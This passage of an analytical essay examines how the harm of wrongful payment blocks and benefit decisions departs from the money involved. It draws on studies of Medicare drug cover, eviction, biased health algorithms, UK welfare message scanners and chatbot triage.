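A one-tap confirmation works well against a thief who has someone's card but not their phone. It does little against a scam in which the victim believes they are paying their landlord or helping a relative, because the victim will tap to confirm. Stopping these payments may require a conversation with someone trained to recognise the scam, which costs more than $4 and takes longer than a few minutes.

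### Decisions with no mild option

Sometimes every option can do serious harm. If an insurer can't tell whether a patient needs an operation tonight, waiting for more information has the same effect as refusing. Approving the operation may be safer for the patient, but an unnecessary operation carries its own risks and takes up surgeon's time that can't be recovered.

Partial approval can help when a treatment can be split into parts. An insurer that doubts whether a patient needs a year of an expensive medicine could pay for the first two weeks while it checks. A patient who needs the medicine then starts on time, and the insurer loses only the price of two weeks' supply if the patient turns out not to need it.

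Scarcity is a harder problem. A system that ranks ambulance calls can't preserve every caller's chance of prompt help while it gathers more information, because sending the only free crew to one address makes the other callers wait. The same applies to the donor kidneys discussed earlier, which deteriorate during any delay. More ambulances would make each ranking error less harmful, but until they are available, the system still has to decide who gets help first.

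## How far the harm of an error departs from the amount

Institutions could go on scoring errors by money if harm rose in proportion to the amount, even if the two weren't equal. Suppose every wrongful block did harm worth half the payment. With a $4 handling fee, the threshold would be 44/120, or about 37%, for an $80 payment and 604/1,800, or about 34%, for a $1,200 payment. The bank would need only one extra number, the ratio of harm to payment, and would never have to ask about anyone's circumstances.

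Scoring errors by the amount of money involved fails if the same amount does far more harm to some people than to others, or if small amounts sometimes do the most harm. The best evidence comes from two US studies, one of medicines and one of rent, in which chance largely determined who lost out.

### Losing $100 a month of drug cover

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, used to have a gap in its cover for prescription drugs. In 2008, a typical patient paid about a quarter of the cost of their drugs until the total cost for the year reached $2,510. They then paid the full price until the total reached $5,726, when generous cover began again. The total reset every January.

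People could join in the month they turned 65, and they all got the same $2,510 for the rest of that calendar year. That came to $228 a month for someone who joined in February and $628 a month for someone who joined in September. A person's birth month therefore had a large effect on their drug budget, although it has very little to do with their health at 65.

Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024), in *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, used this quirk as a natural experiment. From a sample of 358,706 people who joined between 2007 and 2012, they focused on 96,849 whose early spending was high enough that they would probably reach the gap if they joined early in the year, but not if they joined late. In this group, 35% of February joiners were in the gap by the end of the year, compared with 0.6% of September joiners.

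People with smaller budgets took fewer drugs, and more of them died. Each $100 less in monthly budget raised the December death rate by 0.0164 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 6,100 people. That is a 13.9% increase over the month's average rate of 0.118%, though the study's margin of error runs from about 1% to 27%.

The main worry about such a result is that birth month might affect deaths in some other way, for example because people who joined early were a few months older. But being a month older raises the risk of death by less than 1%, whereas joining a month earlier raised it by 9.5%. Chandra and colleagues also found no pattern among the 70% of people who had spent the least, who wouldn't have reached the gap anyway. The pattern reversed among the 3% who had spent the most, which fits the explanation because the early joiners in that group had time to get through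 the gap to the generous cover on the other side. The difference in deaths appeared only in December, when the early joiners were cutting back most, and it faded once prices reset.

The researchers then ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis on similar people whose birth month had no effect on their drug budget, such as 66-year-olds and people whose low income entitled them to cheap drugs all year. This gave them 544 estimates of an effect that shouldn't exist. The real estimate was larger than 97.8% of these, so chance alone would rarely produce a result this large.

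### Who cut back, and on what

Patients with a smaller budget cut back on statins, blood pressure tablets, diabetes drugs (including insulin) and inhalers. They would have come to little harm if they had instead dropped the drugs they needed least. The researchers used machine learning to predict each person's risk of the events that these drugs prevent, such as heart attacks, and compared the third of patients at highest risk with the rest. The table shows how many days' supply patients went without in December for each $100 less in their monthly budget.

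| Type of drug | Lower-risk patients | Highest-risk third |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 0.60 | 2.46 |
| Diabetes | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Lung disease | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The high-risk patients took more heart drugs to begin with, but even as a share of their usual supply, they cut back more than twice as much as the others. Overall cutbacks were similar in richer and poorer areas, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

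A gap of a few weeks in treatment can be dangerous because the body adapts to some drugs and reacts badly when they stop. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1975 trial in which 20 patients alternated between a blood pressure drug and a placebo. Ten had serious heart problems, including six who had a heart attack or died. All of these events happened during the placebo periods, which made up four of the trial's 44 weeks.

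The researchers surveyed 200 people of about the same age who were taking medication. Only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences, such as a stay in hospital, and just over half expected no ill effects from missing a week. A customer with these beliefs might honestly tell a bank that a blocked pharmacy payment didn't matter.

The study also allows a rough estimate of the harm, *h*, in the threshold formula. It estimates that patients lost a year of life for every $11,321 of drugs they didn't buy. Economists often value a year of life at $100,000 or more. At $100,000, going without $80 of drugs does about $707 of harm, or $627 after subtracting the $80 that the patient keeps. A bank using this figure would block an $80 drug purchase only if the probability of fraud was above 89%. The margin of error is again wide, so the threshold could be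 anywhere from 30% to 94%. Even 30% is six times the 5% threshold that results from ignoring the customer's harm.

These thresholds are probably too high for an ordinary declined payment. The patients in the study cut back for weeks and often took several drugs, while many customers whose payment fails will be able to pay the next day.

The estimate of harm is also only an average. A bank could apply it to every pharmacy purchase, which would be better than assuming zero harm, but the bank still would not distinguish the roughly one person in 6,100 who would die from everyone else.

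### Ranking patients by past spending

When a system scores by money, a large amount at least attracts attention, but people who spend little because they can't get what they need can score too low. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the example mentioned earlier, software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It ranks patients by how much their care is likely to cost, as a proxy for need. Unequal access to care keeps Black patients' costs down, so even an accurate cost prediction ranks them too low.

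The researchers compared the software's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among patients it rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The spending on Black patients also included more emergency visits for complications of diabetes and high blood pressure, so the same amount of spending could reflect worse health.

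To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM, a US health policy foundation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A simple fairness check could have missed this. Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study but got 17.7% of the places, and the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. The bias showed up only when the researchers compared the scores with a direct measure of health.

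The finding has influenced how researchers check such systems. Obermeyer and his colleagues offered health systems free help with removing the bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) uses the case to illustrate "label bias" and tells developers to ask whether the outcome they predict is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for spotting a biased outcome early. The method compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions, and could identify the fairest of the three using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.

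That method can help only if someone has already recorded a better outcome measure. A count of chronic illnesses reflects need more closely than a bill does, but it is still a proxy and doesn't show whether a patient has a relative at home who can help, or how much the programme would improve their health.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that the original result came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the 26.3% may not apply elsewhere. But any system that measures need by spending will underestimate the needs of people who spend less because they have less access.

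### Rent arrears and eviction

Tenants who miss rent can lose their homes over a fairly modest debt. The harm done by the eviction itself is hard to measure because tenants facing eviction are usually in trouble already. In *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities*, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) found that tenants' earnings typically fall and their hospital visits rise before the case reaches court, so an evicted tenant who later becomes ill might have become ill anyway.

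The researchers avoided this problem by comparing tenants who got strict judges with tenants who got lenient ones. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, and in New York City, a computer assigns most eviction cases to courtrooms at random, so the two groups were otherwise much alike. Strict judges ordered evictions six or seven percentage points more often than lenient ones, and later differences between the groups should be due to those orders.

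For tenants who lost their cases, landlords had asked for about $2,000 on average in Cook County and $4,600 in New York. Collinson and colleagues linked the court records to data on earnings, shelters, credit and, in New York, hospitals. They estimated the following effects of an eviction order:

| Outcome | Effect of an eviction order |
|---|---|
| Stay in an emergency shelter in the first year | up 3.4 percentage points, from 0.9% |
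| Use of any homelessness service in the second year | up 3.6 percentage points, from 1.2% |
| Earnings per quarter in the first year | down $323 |
| Earnings per quarter in the second year | down $613 |
| Hospital visits in the first year (New York) | up 0.19 per tenant, or 29% |
| Hospital visits for mental health in the first year (New York) | up 0.05 per tenant, more than double |

Over two years, the lost earnings add up to about $3,700, which is nearly twice the average claim in Cook County but less than the average claim in New York. The size of the debt is therefore a reasonable guide to the lost earnings, but not to the total harm, because an eviction order also sends about 34 more tenants in every thousand to a shelter, while most of the others find somewhere else to live. The effect on tenants' overall financial health was also larger five or six years after the case than in the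 first year.

Without random assignment, the estimated losses would have been far larger than those in the table. Comparing evicted tenants with similar renters who never went to court suggests that eviction reduces earnings by about $1,600 a quarter in Cook County and $1,100 in New York. A bank that compared customers it had blocked with customers it hadn't could overestimate the harm in the same way if its filter tends to flag people who are already in difficulty.

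These figures describe only tenants whose result depended on which judge they got, and the effect may be different for those whom any judge would have evicted. The study also measures the effect of an eviction order, which comes several steps after a missed payment. If a bank wrongly blocked 10,000 rent payments and one in a hundred led to an eviction order, the 100 orders would send three or four more people to a shelter. The study supports the shelter estimate, but the one in a hundred is a guess. Most landlords would probably accept the rent a few days late.

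Losing housing support for longer is more dangerous. Collinson and colleagues cite research that found cuts to UK rent subsidies substantially increased arrears and evictions. They also cite a study in which temporary financial help for tenants at risk led to a lasting fall in homelessness.

### The Wandsworth case

A wrongful cut-off can have the same effect as a cut in subsidy. *Computer says no* (2025), by the British civil liberties campaign group Big Brother Watch, describes a mother of three in Wandsworth, London, whom the group calls Maya, who wrongly lost her housing benefit in 2021. Over the next three years she built up about £20,000 of rent arrears, and Wandsworth Council tried to evict her. The council eventually admitted the mistake and paid her £19,281.06.

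The story comes from a group that campaigns against such systems. Maya's lawyers believe that an algorithm used to flag housing benefit claims for review led to the cut-off, but the account includes no proof. The mistake would have done the same damage if a member of staff had made it.

The repayment comes to about £540 a month over three years. A system that scored each missed payment separately would have recorded a series of modest errors, but the total put her home at risk. The final payment covered nearly all of the arrears, but by then she had been through three years of anxiety and sleepless nights.

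The council also had an unusual chance to notice, because it had stopped the benefit and was trying to evict her over the arrears that followed. Anyone who compared the two files could have asked whether stopping the benefit had caused the arrears.

### Who can absorb a loss of $400

How much an error hurts people depends partly on the money they have or can borrow to cover it. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asks American adults how they would pay an unexpected $400 expense. In 2025, as in every year since 2022, 63% said they would use cash, savings or a credit card that they would pay off at the next statement (Federal Reserve, 2026). Most of the others would borrow, sell something or pay over time, but 12% of all adults said they couldn't pay at all.

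The question is about what people would do rather than what they could do, so the remaining 37% includes some who have $400 but prefer to keep it for other bills. News reports sometimes wrongly treat the whole group as people who don't have the money. When asked for the largest emergency expense they could cover from savings alone, 70% of respondents said at least $500, and 18% said less than $100.

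The same $400 error could therefore be a nuisance for most people and a crisis for roughly one in eight. Income is an imperfect guide to which group someone is in. Among adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more, 7% had not paid all their bills in full the month before, and 13% had skipped some medical care that year because of cost. The income weights discussed earlier would give these people less protection than average.

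The $400 question is a better guide to some errors than others. It fits a late benefit payment, because the money doesn't arrive and the person has to find it elsewhere. It is less useful for a declined card, because the buyer still has the money and only needs another way to pay. It overstates how many people could cope with a frozen account, because many of the 63% would rely on savings, which they couldn't reach if their bank froze all their accounts, as Wells Fargo did.

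The evidence on short delays in income is weaker than the evidence on eviction. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 30% of adults had an income that varied from month to month at least occasionally, and 11% had struggled to pay their bills in the past year because of it. Among self-employed people, 22% had struggled for this reason, compared with 10% of employees. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for self-employed people being more likely to have low incomes.

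These answers suggest that the timing of income matters as well as the amount. But people with irregular incomes may differ from others in many ways, and the survey relies on their own view of what caused their difficulties. It also doesn't distinguish a payment that came a week late from a month with no work. The reports of missed bills after Bank of America's freezes also suggest that timing matters, though those freezes lasted weeks or months.

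In the month before the survey, 42% of people who had trouble with their bills had paid one late, and 22% had turned to friends or family for money. A bank that delays someone's wages may therefore also cause a loss to their landlord or a relative, and the bank's records of its customer won't include that loss.

### What a bank or agency would have to measure

The studies of drugs and eviction show that losing a fairly small sum sometimes does great harm. They can't show how often a particular fraud filter or benefits system causes such harm, because none of the people studied lost money through a filter. An institution would have to measure this itself, and its usual records lack most of the data it would need.

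First, the bank needs to know which blocks were wrong. It learns that a payment was fraudulent when it lets the payment through and the cardholder complains, but a blocked payment leaves no such evidence. The bank could approve a small random sample of the payments it would normally block and accept the losses on the fraudulent ones. This wouldn't cause any extra blocks for honest customers.

The bank also needs to find out what happened after it blocked a payment. Its records can show whether the customer made the same purchase an hour later with another of the bank's cards, or whether a rent payment failed and a late fee followed, but not whether someone went without medicine. To learn that, the bank would have to contact a random sample of blocked customers, including those who never complained. It could ask what the payment was for, how long they went without it and what happened as a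 result. A second call a few months later would pick up slower effects, such as an eviction case.

The bank then needs a fair comparison. If the filter blocks payments with a fraud probability above 20%, the bank could compare honest customers whose payments scored just above 20% with those whose payments scored just below. The two groups should be almost identical, except that the first had a payment blocked. If more people in the first group then missed their rent, the block is the likely cause. Like the eviction study, this would measure the harm only for borderline cases.

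A benefits agency could copy the eviction study more closely. If it assigns cases to staff at random and some staff stop benefits more readily than others, it can compare what later happens to the people each staff member handled. It would need to link its files to records of rent arrears, court cases and hospital visits. Researchers already do this kind of work in secure facilities that remove people's names, so caseworkers wouldn't have to see anyone's medical history.

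The hardest problem is that severe harm is rare. Chandra and colleagues calculate that a doctor would need 30,000 patients and a perfect memory to notice that interrupting the patients' drugs had raised their risk of death from 1% to 1.35%. Most doctors have about 2,000 patients. Staff in a bank's call centre are no more able to notice such a pattern from the calls they take.

Rare errors can cause most of the total harm. Suppose one wrongful block in a thousand leads to a hospital stay that does $50,000 of harm, and the rest each cause $5 of annoyance. The average harm is then about $55, and the threshold for blocking an $80 payment should be about 44% instead of 11%. If the bank followed up a thousand wrongly blocked customers, there would be a 37% chance that none of them had gone to hospital, in which case it would conclude that $5 was the right estimate. It would need to follow up about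 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%.

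## Whether a system can read the stakes from what people write

People often write about hardships that a bank's records don't show, such as going without medicine. They tell a benefits office why a payment can't wait, or describe their symptoms to a chatbot. If software could reliably find hardship in this text, an institution could respond without waiting for an appeal.

Suppose three people with diabetes write to a benefits office while their power is off. Ana writes that her insulin is getting warm because of the outage. Ben writes only that his fridge has been off since Tuesday, but he mentioned his insulin in a message two months ago. Carol asks only when her next payment will arrive, and she has never told the office about her diabetes. Ana says what is at stake for her, and a system could infer the same about Ben from his earlier message. Even better software couldn't tell what is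 at stake for Carol from what she has written.

### The UK's scanner for benefit messages

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes, can write to their case manager in an online journal. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs software on about 2 million of these messages a month to find any that suggest a risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record of how the tool works, explains that the software searches each message for weighted words and phrases. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability.

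Suppose, using invented weights, that every message starts at −5, a probability of 0.7%. The word "eviction" adds 2 and the phrase "no food" adds 3. A message with only "eviction" totals −3, or about 5%, while one with both totals 0, or 50%. If the probability is above the threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. Specialist staff used to flag messages by hand, which took over 24 hours.

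In 2024 the scanner had a recall of 79.7% and a precision of 15.3%. Out of every 100 urgent messages, it caught about 80 and missed about 20. It flagged about 520 messages to catch those 80, so about 440 of the flags were false.

This precision is slightly better than the trauma service's, described earlier, and it is tolerable for a similar reason. The flag only affects which messages case managers open first, and they eventually read them all, as the trade news site PublicTechnology points out, so a false flag makes other people wait slightly longer. If a flag released money or lifted a fraud block, 440 false ones would do much more harm.

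Precision is also low partly because urgent messages are rare. If 1% of messages were urgent, the scanner would wrongly flag only about 4.5% of the rest. The hypothetical hardship signal in the payment example wrongly flagged 10% of low-stakes customers, yet its precision was twice as high because 5% of customers had high stakes.

The recall figure is harder to trust. The developers trained and tested the model on 53,635 messages that support staff had flagged as urgent and about 5.35 million that they hadn't. But staff had flagged only messages containing particular key words, and DWP acknowledges that some urgent messages may therefore be labelled non-urgent in the data. If only 70 out of 100 urgent messages contained a key word, a scanner that caught 79.7% of those 70 and none of the others would have a true recall of 56%, but a test against the staff's flags would still give 79.7%.

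The same labels could make the precision look too low, because the test would count a correctly flagged urgent message as a false alarm if the message had no key word. Case managers can now flag messages the scanner missed, which may have corrected some of these problems in the 2024 figures, depending on how consistently they do it.

DWP can readily check how many urgent messages the scanner misses, because its staff read the unflagged messages anyway. If 1% of messages are urgent and the scanner misses a fifth of them, about one in 470 unflagged messages is urgent. To find 20 misses, case managers would need to record their own judgement of about 9,500 unflagged messages, a small fraction of a month's total. A bank would have to ring its customers for similar evidence.

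Even with perfect labels, the scanner would probably miss Ben, because it processes the text of one message without context. DWP accepts that this may cause some errors but notes that it also reduces how much sensitive information the tool processes. Unusual spelling can cause errors too. DWP considered using large language models for this task but doesn't currently do so.

### The scanner for letters

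For paper mail, DWP does use a language model. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the system processes about 25,000 scanned documents a day, mostly letters that don't use a DWP form. It converts them, including any handwriting, to text, removes personal details, and looks for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as financial hardship, domestic abuse and risk of suicide. Staff receive a daily list of letters that may need attention, look up the originals and decide whether to act. The list has no effect on anyone's benefits.

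Developers trained the model, BART, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it doesn't rely on a list of phrases. The system can pair a letter with a statement such as "this person is in financial hardship" and have BART estimate whether the letter supports it. In principle, this could detect hardship when someone writes that the family has eaten nothing but toast since Sunday, even if the developers hadn't anticipated that example.

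There is little published evidence on whether DWP's letter scanner works. The developers tested it on at least 15 invented letters for each theme, some publicly available examples, and two real letters with personal details removed. DWP reports that the model handled the test set "without failure" but gives no figures for precision or recall. Fifteen successes in a row are weak evidence, since a scanner that missed 18% of letters would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 15. The developers also used these documents to adjust the model's thresholds, so the test was easier than a fresh set of letters would have been. After the launch, staff checked the scanner's output every day, which can reveal false alarms but not people whose letters it failed to flag.

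The scanner has also drawn criticism over privacy. Toth (2025) reported in *AI use for welfare system in doubt* that an internal DWP assessment had concluded that people whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called it "deeply troubling" to process medical and financial details without people's knowledge and consent.

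In *DWP AI*, Anna Dent describes using freedom of information requests to find out more about the model. DWP told her that it was "pre-trained", and she asked how, and whether the department was confident that it caught every vulnerable person. The record DWP published in November 2025 names the model but gives no figure for recall, so her second question remains open.

Detecting hardship also achieves nothing if staff don't act on it. In June 2026, an adviser told a UK parliamentary committee about claimants whose records already had a vulnerability marker that nobody had taken note of.

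### When the message contains the facts

Today's chatbots use language models much larger than BART and can handle long, complicated messages. The most relevant tests of whether they recognise the stakes a person describes come from medical triage, where they have to judge how soon someone needs care.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots messages based on 112 invented psychiatric cases. Each message contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. The chatbots recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5% (margin of error about 2% to 16%), and recognised the rest as emergencies. Across all levels of urgency, 97% of their 786 wrong answers were too cautious.

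In the emergencies they missed, the chatbots had often detected that the person was getting much worse, but they chose the lower level because the message mentioned no suicidal intent, violence or other typical sign. They reported high confidence in all 23 of these cases, so a rule that sends cases to a human when the chatbot is unsure would not have caught them.

This caution is reassuring for someone in danger, but it would be a problem for a system that has to rank people. The chatbots correctly rated only about 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. If a system marks most moderate cases as urgent, staff can't tell whom to help first. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

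Real messages are also likely to be less complete. The ones in this study had a median length of 564 words, and a language model wrote them with instructions to leave out nothing important.

### What the ChatGPT Health result means

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported a much more alarming figure in a better-known study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and produced 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether they faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. In 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department at once.

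The 52% figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses, all to four case descriptions covering two conditions. These were a severe asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, the emergency that the insulin buyer risks. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% therefore shows a serious weakness with two conditions that can worsen quickly, but it isn't an estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general.

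In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models. In the original test, the model had to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. The researchers kept the medical facts the same but varied the wording and the form of the answer.

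| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency answers scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's style | Letter | 21% |

The 50% is weaker support for the original result than it appears, because every free-text answer counted as a miss advised the patient to see someone the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so these answers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages also made the advice depend on information the model didn't have, for example by telling the patient to go to the emergency department if their blood sugar was above a certain level.

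"Go now if your sugar is above 250" is useful advice to a person with a glucose meter, but a system that has to label the case as urgent or not will lose the condition. Any system that converts text into a hardship flag can lose information in the same way. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that a test which forbids a chatbot from asking questions can't measure how well it would do if it could ask them. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show that it is safe.

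Another result from the original study is harder to attribute to the format. One case described a suicidal man who had thought of a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions when the description contained only his symptoms and history, but in none after Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger. In additional cases, the banner appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had. A hardship signal with this fault could miss a clearly stated need because the person also mentioned something reassuring but irrelevant.

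Some models also recognise stated stakes better than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Detecting high stakes inside the model

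An institution could have a large language model check every conversation for signs that someone has a lot to lose, but this gets expensive with millions of messages. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested a cheaper method for conversations that a language model is already handling.

As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations, which capture some of the token's meaning in context. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, in this case whether the conversation could lead to significant harm.

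The researchers' preferred design, an attention probe, calculates two numbers for each token. One is a stakes score, *s*, and the other determines a weight, *w*, for how much the token should count. The weights add up to one, and the probe's estimate is

probability of high stakes = σ(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Training consists of finding the weights and scores that best separate high-stakes from low-stakes examples, while the language model itself stays unchanged.

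McKenzie and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes conversations using activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They trained the probes on conversations written by another model, GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and posts about mental health. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, which means they scored a random high-stakes conversation higher than a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. They did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation, because Llama had already calculated the activations.

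A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged only 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. In the test data, half of the conversations were high-stakes. If the real share were 1%, then out of 10,000 conversations the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and wrongly flag 99 others, so only 30% of its flags would be correct.

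McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter. It scores every conversation, and a larger model examines those with the least certain scores. For most of the larger models they tried, this combination did better than either method alone with the same amount of compute. The probe also improved when trained on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

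The tests were probably easier than real use because GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, and the researchers removed conversations whose stakes it found ambiguous. The probe also reacts to individual words. It classified a question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency".

Such a probe might detect the stakes in Ana's message about her insulin. It could connect Ben's fridge to his insulin only if the text the main model was processing included his earlier message. An institution would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models don't usually provide.

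### When the clue is in the person's history

Advice that looks safe can look unsafe once the reader knows who asked for it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with it.

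The answers scored about 5, or "safe", without a user profile. The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", with the profile of a highly vulnerable user, and 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. The chatbots had given everyone advice suited to an average person, and the users with the least room for error differed most from that person.

To test whether it helps when users say more about themselves, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose only to almost 4. People's choice of facts wasn't the main problem, because the five health facts they said they would be most likely to share overlapped almost completely with the five that professionals considered most important.

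The remaining gap may have two causes. The chatbot may have lacked something important, since it had at most five kinds of information while the judge had a profile with 14. It may also have failed to use the information it had. Kempermann and colleagues call their study exploratory and didn't check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

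In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same scale to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A language model rated the answers without any background, and roughly one in five conversations was high-risk, meaning it contained an answer scored 3 or below.

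The researchers then used a language model to build a profile of each person from their earlier conversations, with lasting facts such as chronic illnesses, medication and money problems. They could do this for 5,657 of the conversations, from 427 people. When the judge also had the profile, it changed between 25.2% and 26.3% of its low-risk ratings to high-risk in every country. It changed only 6% to 10% of its high-risk ratings to low-risk.

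The share of conversations rated high-risk rose the most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points, from among the lowest of any topic to among the highest. Heavy lifting is fine for most people who ask about it, but it can injure someone recovering from surgery, who may have mentioned the surgery only in a conversation weeks earlier.

These figures don't describe ChatGPT users in general, because the participants were volunteers from a site for paid online tasks, and those with usable histories had riskier conversations to begin with. A model produced the ratings, and the researchers didn't know whether anyone came to harm. One researcher read 128 high-risk conversations and identified a specific problem in each, but this checked the ratings made without profiles.

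A judge might also become stricter simply because it sees a list of illnesses. Researchers could test this by giving the judge a stranger's profile as a placebo, like the ones in the Medicare study. If the judge still changed one in four ratings, the person's own history would explain little of the effect.

More capable models may not solve the problem on their own. Before the researchers added any profiles, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and answer more. In the high-risk cases they examined, the person had usually disclosed the relevant facts. ChatGPT used those facts to adjust its tone and content, but not to add a warning or suggest seeing a doctor.

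Past messages could help with payments too. In the payment example, 5% of customers would lose $500 and the rest $5, and the threshold based on average harm was about 31%. Suppose a system uses past messages to identify a tenth of customers, 40% of whom would lose $500. The average harm in that group is $203, so its threshold rises to 73%. For everyone else, the average harm falls to $10.50 and the threshold to 16%.

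To do this, the bank would have to keep and search its customers' messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that tools that protect people by building health profiles could also make those people easier to watch. They suggest profiles that stay on the person's device, expire, or remain under the person's control. McKenzie and colleagues are similarly concerned that probes for a user's vulnerabilities could help someone manipulate that user.

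### When the stake appears nowhere

In the group that the bank picked out, 60% of customers would still lose only $5. If nothing in their messages or records distinguishes them from the other 40%, a better model can't tell them apart, because the same information always leads to the same estimate. At best, it can estimate the average harm for customers whose information is the same. The only remedies are to get more information or to choose an action that does little damage however much a customer stands to lose.

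Current models rarely ask users for missing information about the stakes. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept both pictures and text on 5,181 scenarios built from 584 real images. Each scenario had a user profile that the model didn't receive. In one example, someone sends a photo of baklava, which contains nuts, and the danger depends on an allergy they haven't mentioned. The models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time instead of asking about the user. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at detecting that information was missing.

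Without the profile, none of the models scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety. Their scores rose substantially when they received it, so they could often use the information. The low scores are partly unavoidable, because part of the score is for tailoring advice to the user, which no model can do without information about that person. The lack of questions is stronger evidence of a fault, because the models could have asked for that information.

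Cheerful photos also made the models less responsive to signs of risk in the text. When the researchers traced this effect inside two models, they found that information from the image altered the representation of the text at an early stage, which makes the effect hard to correct later. They therefore built a small monitor, PRISM, that uses the image and question to predict beforehand whether the model should stop and ask. It separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.978.

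That result comes from scenarios in which the researchers gave every user a vulnerability that mattered. In ordinary use, most people who send a photo of baklava have no allergy, and an assistant that questioned all of them would soon become annoying. Deciding whether to ask involves the same kind of trade-off as setting the threshold. If one in 50 of these people has a nut allergy and a reaction would do $1,000 of harm, a question that prevents the reaction is worth asking if it causes less than $20 of trouble per person.

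Sometimes the system doesn't need to ask what is at stake. The assistant could mention that baklava contains nuts, which protects people with an allergy and takes everyone else a few seconds to read. A benefits office could help Carol in the same way by ending every reply about payment dates with a phone number for people who can't wait that long.

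## Whether the people with most to lose disclose hardship or appeal

A phone number at the end of every reply helps Carol only if she calls it. Hardship declarations and appeals have the same weakness, because they also depend on the affected person to act.

The earlier calculation for appeals assumed that every honest customer with $500 to lose would contest a wrongful block. Suppose instead that only a share *s* of them do, and that a reviewer still lifts the block before any harm. The average cost per payment is then

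$21.85 − $14.70 × *s*,

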